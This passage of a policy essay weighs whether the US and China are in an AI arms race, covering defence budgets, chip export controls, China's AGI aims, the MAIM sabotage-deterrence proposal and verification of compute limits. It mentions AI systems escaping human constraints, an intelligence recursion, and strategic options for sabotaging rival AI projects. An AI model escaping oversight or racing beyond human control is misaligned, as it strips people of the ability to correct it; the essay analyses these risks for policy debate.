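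Scharre also fears that armed forces will hurry their testing. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, engineers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed pressure to meet a funding deadline. Similar deadlines could lead armed forces to test AI inadequately even without an arms race, though a rival would add to the pressure.

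### Who tells the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, offers an explanation for why so many people in Washington would think there is an AI arms race if there isn't one. It traces how technology companies have used fear of China to get what they want from the government. One of the four summarises the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

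In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2025 OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for looser copyright rules. Palantir and Scale AI, which warned Congress or the public about China, won large defence contracts.

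The AI Now Institute calls the arms race label "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them government support. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, people who declare an arms race usually want more spending or to criticise whoever is in charge.

None of this shows that the race is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true claim. Transformer grants that some of those who believe in the race are sincere. A stronger objection is that people draw opposite conclusions from the same story. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that the United States can beat China. Nvidia wants looser ones and says America wins by sharing its technology. Officials under President Biden tried to keep China from reaching AGI first. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and think that winning means getting the rest of the world to use American chips and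 software. Both tighter and looser export limits are defended as ways to win the race, so saying that there is a race doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) also argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the story of an AI race could start a real one, by setting off a security dilemma in which each round of investment seems to confirm that the race was real all along. Contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge University give a similar warning, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

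Some evidence suggests that race talk influences decisions. When Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the use of military AI in more systems, he said it would be a race in which "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. That is one person's remark, but it describes how the sceptics think race talk affects decisions.

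The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence of an arms race than it looks. The Californian bill would have required safety tests for powerful models, and opponents warned that it would let China take the lead. But when the governor vetoed it in 2024, his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, emphasizes American actions more than rhetoric. In a 2025 essay with Alvin Graylin, excerpted by Longterm Wiki, he argues that American attempts to cut China off from advanced chips are backfiring because China has responded by working harder to supply itself. This claim is easier to check than one about the effects of rhetoric.

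### Military budgets and drones

Scharre's 2020 figure is out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a $1.5 trillion budget for fiscal year 2027, 42 percent more than the year before. The request included about $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of that would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

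Much of the increase of more than 24,000 percent in the Pentagon's request for unmanned systems reflects a change in bookkeeping, so the figure exaggerates the evidence for an arms race. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's work on these systems, including purchases, maintenance and training. Total spending on drones and counter-drone technology is a better measure, and ExecutiveGov reports that it would triple.

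Even that may overstate the pace. Only about $1 billion of the group's money is in the ordinary budget, according to Puresource News, a minor outlet. The other $53 billion would come from outside that budget, and the group could take up to five years to commit it. If it committed that money evenly over five years and the rest of the request went ahead, American spending on drones would rise by about 30 percent in the first year. That is still faster than the highest rates Wallace gave for an arms race.

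| Spending | Growth | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI request, 2021 to 2024 | About 31 percent a year | It rose only from about $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion |
| All US defence, 2027 request | 42 percent | Congress can cut it |
| US drones and counter-drone technology, 2027 request | About 200 percent | Much of the money may be spread over five years |
| China's official defence budget, 2023 to 2025 | 7.2 percent a year | It leaves out some military spending |

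The American figures all exceed Wallace's threshold of 10 percent. The 42 percent figure is the most relevant because his definition concerns total military spending. China's official budget is growing faster than his normal rate but doesn't reach the threshold. An arms race requires two countries to build up abnormally fast at the same time, and judging by public budget figures, only the United States plans to do so.

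China doesn't publish what it spends on military AI. In 2021 CSET estimated from published contracts that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it, which would put both China and the United States in the low billions at that time. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. China certainly has uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, which it displayed at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade is poor evidence of how fast it is buying them.

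Evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other is mixed. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 in response to China, planning to field huge numbers of cheap, expendable drones. By 2025 the programme was struggling without steady funding or a permanent home, as Defense One (2026) reports, and the Pentagon folded it into the new group. A country in an arms race would probably have given the programme both.

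A Pentagon official explained the 2027 budget request to DefenseScoop (2026) by pointing to Ukraine, where cheap drones now fight each other in large numbers. If the United States and China are both learning from that war, they could build up at the same time without either responding to the other. That may not last, because each can see what the other is buying and may respond to it regardless of where the idea came from.

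In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that arms race dynamics in battlefield AI are "already observable". They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and they expect smaller wars to speed up the competition by showing what works. Russia and Ukraine are building drones against each other, but they are at war, so this is weak evidence about how rivals behave in peacetime. Scharre adds that people still control most of Ukraine's drones remotely, and that the drones don't cooperate with one another. Much of the spending budgeted for autonomous warfare may therefore involve little AI.

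Scharre is right that military AI as a whole doesn't meet the definition of an arms race, but his case is much weaker for drones and other autonomous weapons. If Congress grants most of the request, the United States will have met the definition's requirement for pace, and the remaining doubt will be about what China is spending and why.

### Private money

Private investment in AI is growing faster than any defence ministry could increase its spending. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. But most of the money is in the United States, where private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Chinese figure leaves out a good deal of state support.

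The same gap exists between individual companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Nvidia sold more than that to the largest cloud companies in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

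In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The investment figures fit the race among companies much better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still try to outspend one another if every Chinese laboratory closed.

Scharre argues that counting private money would raise the totals but weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race, since most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. That is true of the companies' motives, but a Chinese general would care more about what the Pentagon could do with their data centres in a war, especially when the secretary of defense is ordering AI into military systems. The private boom can therefore make China less safe without being an arms build-up.

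Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the spending can buy a lasting lead, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Its release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it four months later. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of better ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

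Chipmaking is different, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. The machines that print the finest circuits require enormous investment and skills that nobody has fully written down, so leads in that industry have lasted for decades. A government that wants to hold back a rival has much more to gain by controlling chips than by guarding ideas.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly because some officials feared what would happen if China reached AGI first. The controls made China's existing policy of building its own chip industry more urgent. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

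The Trump administration at first seemed to want looser chip controls. In May 2025 it announced it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls inherited from Biden. That summer it also let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip weakened to comply with the rules. The Chinese government responded by summoning Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and Nvidia denied there were any. In August the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to keep such chips out of government and defence work and to push harder for self-sufficiency.

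The sharpest exchange began at the end of September, when the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Within two weeks China announced much wider controls on rare earth exports. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The American suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

In January 2026 the United States loosened its rules again, to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20. American officials had previously refused almost all applications to sell the H200 there, but would now consider each one separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. Chips above a set level of performance remained off limits, an American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment,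 and the sales could not delay orders from American customers.

The seller also could ship China no more than half as many of a given chip, in total, as it had shipped to American customers. The Bureau says its conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The shipment limit is stricter than it looks because it applies to each product separately. Once American customers move on to newer chips, the American total for the H200 stops growing, and the cap on H200 sales to China stops rising with it.

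These rules still let Chinese companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau clarified that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever their data centres are (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but they could still use chips over the internet if someone else owned them. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China as well. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to the woman who used to run Megaspeed.

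On 16 November the administration extended the controls to remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences, because the government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

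A new rule gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which reports the findings of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry. The firm estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. It also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas.

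The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company would stop shipping even the chips it had licences to sell to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no revenue from them. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that such sales came to $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia still had American permission, so low Chinese demand is a likely reason for the halt. The Megaspeed scandal gave the company another reason to be careful.

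How well China can manage without Nvidia is uncertain. In May 2025 UTS described Huawei's Ascend 910C as comparable to the best American chips. Chris McGuire was more sceptical in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment: Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia*. He explained that the controls have split production into two systems, since Chinese designers can no longer have their AI chips made in Taiwan. Total computing power is what counts, so China can make up for worse chips by using more of them, but only up to a point.

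The United States and China have been responding to each other. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a snowball effect in which the United States takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and China looks for ways to retaliate, possibly including pressure on Taiwan. This pattern of retaliation is much better evidence of reciprocity than the drone budgets are.

Still, the dispute differs from a classic arms race, in which both sides keep building and neither dares to stop. The United States relaxed its controls in May 2025 and January 2026, and the two governments suspended their harshest measures together. When Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that officials might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said he understood both sides. Concern for the relationship can evidently delay a restriction.

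The controls are also meant to slow the rival's build-up, whereas the race before 1914 was about building more ships. They belong in an arms race only if denying an enemy the means to make weapons counts as arming. The security dilemma exists either way. The United States restricted China's access to chips to make itself safer, but China felt less safe and tried to become independent, and a China that makes its own chips will be harder to restrain.

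### Whether China is racing to AGI

Americans worry most about AGI, and on this point sceptics of an arms race rely mainly on Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a finish line less strongly than the English term does.

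The government's inaction is better evidence of its intentions than its choice of words. A state determined to reach AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce computing power in one or two projects, but Transformer finds no concerted move to do this.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than those in their government's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, announced a path to superintelligence and described AGI as only a step on the way. But as the investment figures show, Chinese companies have far less to spend than their American competitors. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical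 world.

China might be holding back for lack of chips, which complicates all this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. China has strong industries and plenty of data about them, so spreading AI through the economy suits it better. That explains China's policy well, but not what China would do if it had as many chips as the United States. State support for chipmaking could eventually end the shortage, and China could then use the same chips for factories or for a race to AGI.

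Talk of an AI race has been common in Washington since 2017, yet Chinese policy documents still treat AGI as a minor matter. That counts against the idea that talk alone can start a race. China did speed up its drive to make its own chips, but this followed American restrictions on what it could buy.

A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, makes the Chinese position harder to interpret. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about these dangers to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

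The essay weakens the claim that Chinese officials see AI only as an industrial tool. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI and then try to build it first, and a leader who takes an intelligence explosion seriously might do that. But the essay is about governing AI and describes an intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone. If China's leaders share that view, they should want to avoid a race more than they did when they saw AI as an industrial tool.

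An essay in a party journal shows which ideas the party is willing to promote, but it does not show what the state will do. Alibaba's announcement is no better evidence of state plans, because companies want to impress customers and investors. A decision to concentrate China's best chips in one or two laboratories would be much stronger evidence that China had begun to race.

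## The case that rivals can hold each other in check

The American chip controls are one country's attempt to hold another back. Some strategists think the great powers could restrain each other, even without mutual trust. The powers could threaten to disable any project that would let one of them dominate the rest, or they could agree on narrow limits that each can verify. Both approaches require a government to know roughly what its rivals are building.

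### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They argued that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start such a project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

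Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and anonymous sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes are more severe. The most extreme are nuclear weapons, which could destroy AI sites or, if detonated high in the atmosphere, wreck electronics across a continent. An attacker would probably start with the mild options and escalate only if the project continued, which would leave time to negotiate.

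MAIM is chiefly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. Aschenbrenner expects this step to set off an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman count preventive attack among the dangers of racing, whereas MAIM would use the fear of such an attack to stop the race.

Delaney points out that MAIM is both a prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's most threatening projects and a recommendation that they make the threat of sabotage more stable. To do this, they would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and avoid protecting them so heavily that only missiles could stop the work.

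Deterrence is difficult when the prize is very large. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and dominance at 100. If it bids for dominance, its rivals stop it with probability *s*, leaving it with 2. The bid is then worth 100(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, which is less than 3 only when *s* is above about 0.99. If a failed bid left the state no worse off than restraint, it should try even with a tiny chance of success. Three RAND researchers made this last objection, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

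Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can aim the threat at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion. A state that avoided those methods would keep a valuable AI programme, so it would have something to lose. If a state raced anyway, it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Its refusal to negotiate would also show other states what it wanted.

The threat is stronger if a failed bid also leads to war. If the state values war at −97, it should hold back once *s* is above about one half. But this requires its rivals to be willing to start a war over a data centre.

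### Whether the threat would work

MAIM can work only if rivals detect a dangerous project in time and all sides know roughly what would provoke sabotage. The sabotage must also succeed without starting a wider war. Critics doubt that any of these conditions would be met.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that it is hard to detect a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Chips and data centres reveal little about algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it came out in January 2025. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack, or it might miss a new design that brings China to superintelligence. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to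 steal its work, so efforts to improve detection could cause a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be long enough to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, reports in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that others think a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. MIRI also finds the original proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

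It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack. AI systems take over research gradually, so a company could move towards full automation in steps that each seem too small to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, whereas a recursion could begin quietly inside a company.

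Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival what AI development the attacker won't tolerate. Elsewhere they say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because a government whose training run fails for unknown reasons doesn't learn who objected or what they objected to.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could succeed because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The laboratories' poor security would help an attacker, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI replies that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it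 could have. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down.

Slowing a project down may be enough, however. If China is six months behind and delays American companies by six months, it catches up, and the United States loses the lead it would need to dominate anyone. China would find it difficult to do this repeatedly while the United States did the same in return.

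On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. The strikes may have been the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any conflict. Cheap drones can evidently put a data centre out of action, but these were ordinary cloud facilities in small Gulf states during a war. An attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be much harder and far more dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons.

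MAIM also depends on AI projects staying fairly easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to stop cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. But Chinese hackers who can sabotage a laboratory can also steal from it. Some security specialists want the opposite policy, in which the United States tries to deter sabotage as well as theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for it to do so by committing itself to responses such as economic sanctions, and describes the lack of a clear posture as a significant gap.

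The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to war. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, striking first is the normal response to a threatening project. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In their view, the race to superintelligence creates the danger of attack, and MAIM gives governments a way to manage it.

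That is a good answer if governments already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mazarr finds little sign that American or Chinese leaders do. If he is right, announcing that preventive attacks are now normal could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to control.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The inputs are personal guesses, and they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

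MIRI would keep the idea of deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But countries would give up some benefits of advanced AI long before anyone knew whether the next model was dangerous.

### How to avoid being attacked

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a country could dissuade a rival from attacking its AI projects. He sorts the options into denial, punishment and reassurance.

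Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can shoot down missiles, hide or harden its facilities, and spread its computing over many sites, including some in allied countries. Most of the cost comes at the start, and the extra security may slow the country's own AI work. An attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, and a hack takes so few resources that it may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

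Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. The United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China, so this may be cheaper than protecting every laboratory and power line. It should work well against a missile attack, because the culprit would be obvious, and less well against covert sabotage. Threatening equal damage is not enough, because a country that is losing the race might be glad to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's.

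Reassurance means making peace look better than war. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose decisively. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a fear of "trampling", in which the United States uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. To ease this fear, the leading country could share technology, let others observe its programme, or even leave its data centres exposed so that rivals could punish it for aggression. Delaney also mentions building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would limit itself in this way.

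These approaches partly conflict. A country can't protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals, and sharing technology gives those rivals more power to attack. Spare computing capacity and a better ability to trace cyberattacks have fewer drawbacks, because they make a country safer without threatening anyone. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory go against that advice.

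Two later proposals focus mainly on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr would add formal US and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind.

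Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would allow one country to take control. His plan depends on this. Resilient data centres would protect a country about to dominate everyone else if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about a sudden leap. But if Mazarr is right, MAIM risks a war to prevent a takeover that wasn't going to happen.

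### The dead zone for arms control

Agreements might restrain rivals with less danger. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and both are deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces.

If inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a system is military, they have to look inside. For an AI model, that could mean examining its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. An inspector who learned enough to confirm a country was obeying the rules would also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by comparison, learn little about the host country's conventional forces. Governments will refuse AI inspections this intrusive even if an agreement would benefit them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore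 reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for general models.

They expect AI to push other weapons into the dead zone as well. Small adjustments could let a network of crop-monitoring drones find soldiers instead. Warships are usually recognizable partly because they have to house a crew, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry hidden missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship.

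Governments can make military equipment easier to tell apart from civilian equipment. American and Soviet planners did this with rockets, though for other reasons, when they moved nuclear missiles into hardened underground silos while civilian space agencies kept launching from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and AI companies to form a cartel that would do this deliberately for AI. Its members would put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and require the systems to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Auditors would check compliance. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members.

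Members would still compete. They would gain from showing their strength, since a weapon nobody knows about can't deter an attack. They could also still limit particular weapons later.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Armed forces are rich customers and could buy only from members. Exclusion can also be expensive. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments can also provide enforcement that companies couldn't afford, as 86 countries do with border checks on diamonds.

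The proposed mark identifies military systems only when their owners follow the rules, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. A cheater could leave off the mark, and finding the cheater would require inspections of civilian AI, which is where the dead zone begins. Vaynman and Volpe hope that if the standards become routine early, secret work outside them will be costly and difficult. That seems more plausible for ships and drones, which eventually have to leave the factory, than for software.

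Vaynman and Volpe also say their cartel can work only if a secret lead is short and cheating brings a limited advantage. They assume that the main powers will reach each milestone in AI at about the same time and that being first to AGI won't let anyone eliminate a rival. Those who want to race or to threaten sabotage mostly assume the opposite, so the cartel would not satisfy them. It would make ordinary military competition less deceptive but would not slow a race to superintelligence.

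### Checking a limit on computing power

An agreement could partly avoid the dead zone by limiting how much computing power anyone uses to train a model, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would then need to know more about chips than about algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a system, in which governments would ban training runs above a set size, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let one another check compliance.

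Barnett, who works at MIRI, concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to control than running one. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its owner has no reliable way to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

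| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles and military sites | Feasible for new chips; harder for those already sold |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and switched on | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing unless the owner allows deeper access | Visits need mainly political agreement |
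| Monitoring power use | Large undeclared data centres | Small clusters and the purpose of large ones | Possible now, largely from outside |
| Checks built into hardware | Where chips are and whether they are training a model | Older chips without the checks, and successful tampering | Early research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or out of reach | Interviews are possible now; protecting informants in a closed state is not |

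AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few plants make the best ones. Chipmaking therefore looks very much like a choke point, although Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories. Chips are harder to find once they leave the factory, and the restricted Nvidia chips already in China show how many can escape controls. A treaty would require both governments to help with the count, but Barnett warns that they might stockpile chips before it took effect or refuse to open military data centres.

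Power use is a good way to find a very large site. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The chips that trained South Korea's A.X K1 would need only about two megawatts, no more than many factories use. Electricity meters also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Checks built into the hardware are meant to fill that gap. A chip's response time to signals from computers at known locations could show roughly where it is. Other checks could show whether it was training a model, ideally without revealing the owner's secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja call research on location checks and AI-assisted inspections early but promising. Barnett worries that a country might learn to fool the monitors, or that its rivals might merely suspect it had. As a last resort, countries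 could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. This needs no new technology, but the countries would lose all the income those chips would earn.

Interviews and informants can reveal things that monitoring hardware can't. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers regularly, and thinks so few of them can advance the frontier that others would notice if several disappeared into a secret project. Informants would probably expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating because, as Arnold points out, Chinese companies must help their government on request and the Chinese state can watch its citizens much more closely than the American government can.

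Governments don't need perfect checks. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that its rival is keeping an agreement, and its inspectors would catch a cheater nine times in ten and never accuse an honest country. If they find no violation, its confidence rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96 percent. That is enough for the version of the trust game that required five-sixths confidence, but not for the one that required 99 percent. A second, equally good and fully independent method that also found no violation would raise the figure to 99.6 percent. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, since a well-hidden site may escape both inspectors and chip counters. An informant inside the project could still expose it, which is a good reason to combine technical checks with human sources.

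Agreements to limit computing power would weaken over time even if nobody cheated. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The table applies these estimates to a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips to train today, assuming training time and chip performance stay the same.

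| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until 1,000 chips are enough | Time until 10 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps individual computers. Developers might also train one model across many small clusters that each obey the rules. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a capable state might disguise its traffic. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing used to run a trained model, and some models become more capable when they run for longer.

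For these reasons Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well. Governments would then have to show each other that they had no classified AI programmes, which brings back the problem of secrecy. The restrictions would also become far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviews with human scientists would no longer reveal much about it.

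## Whether AI would concentrate power or spread it

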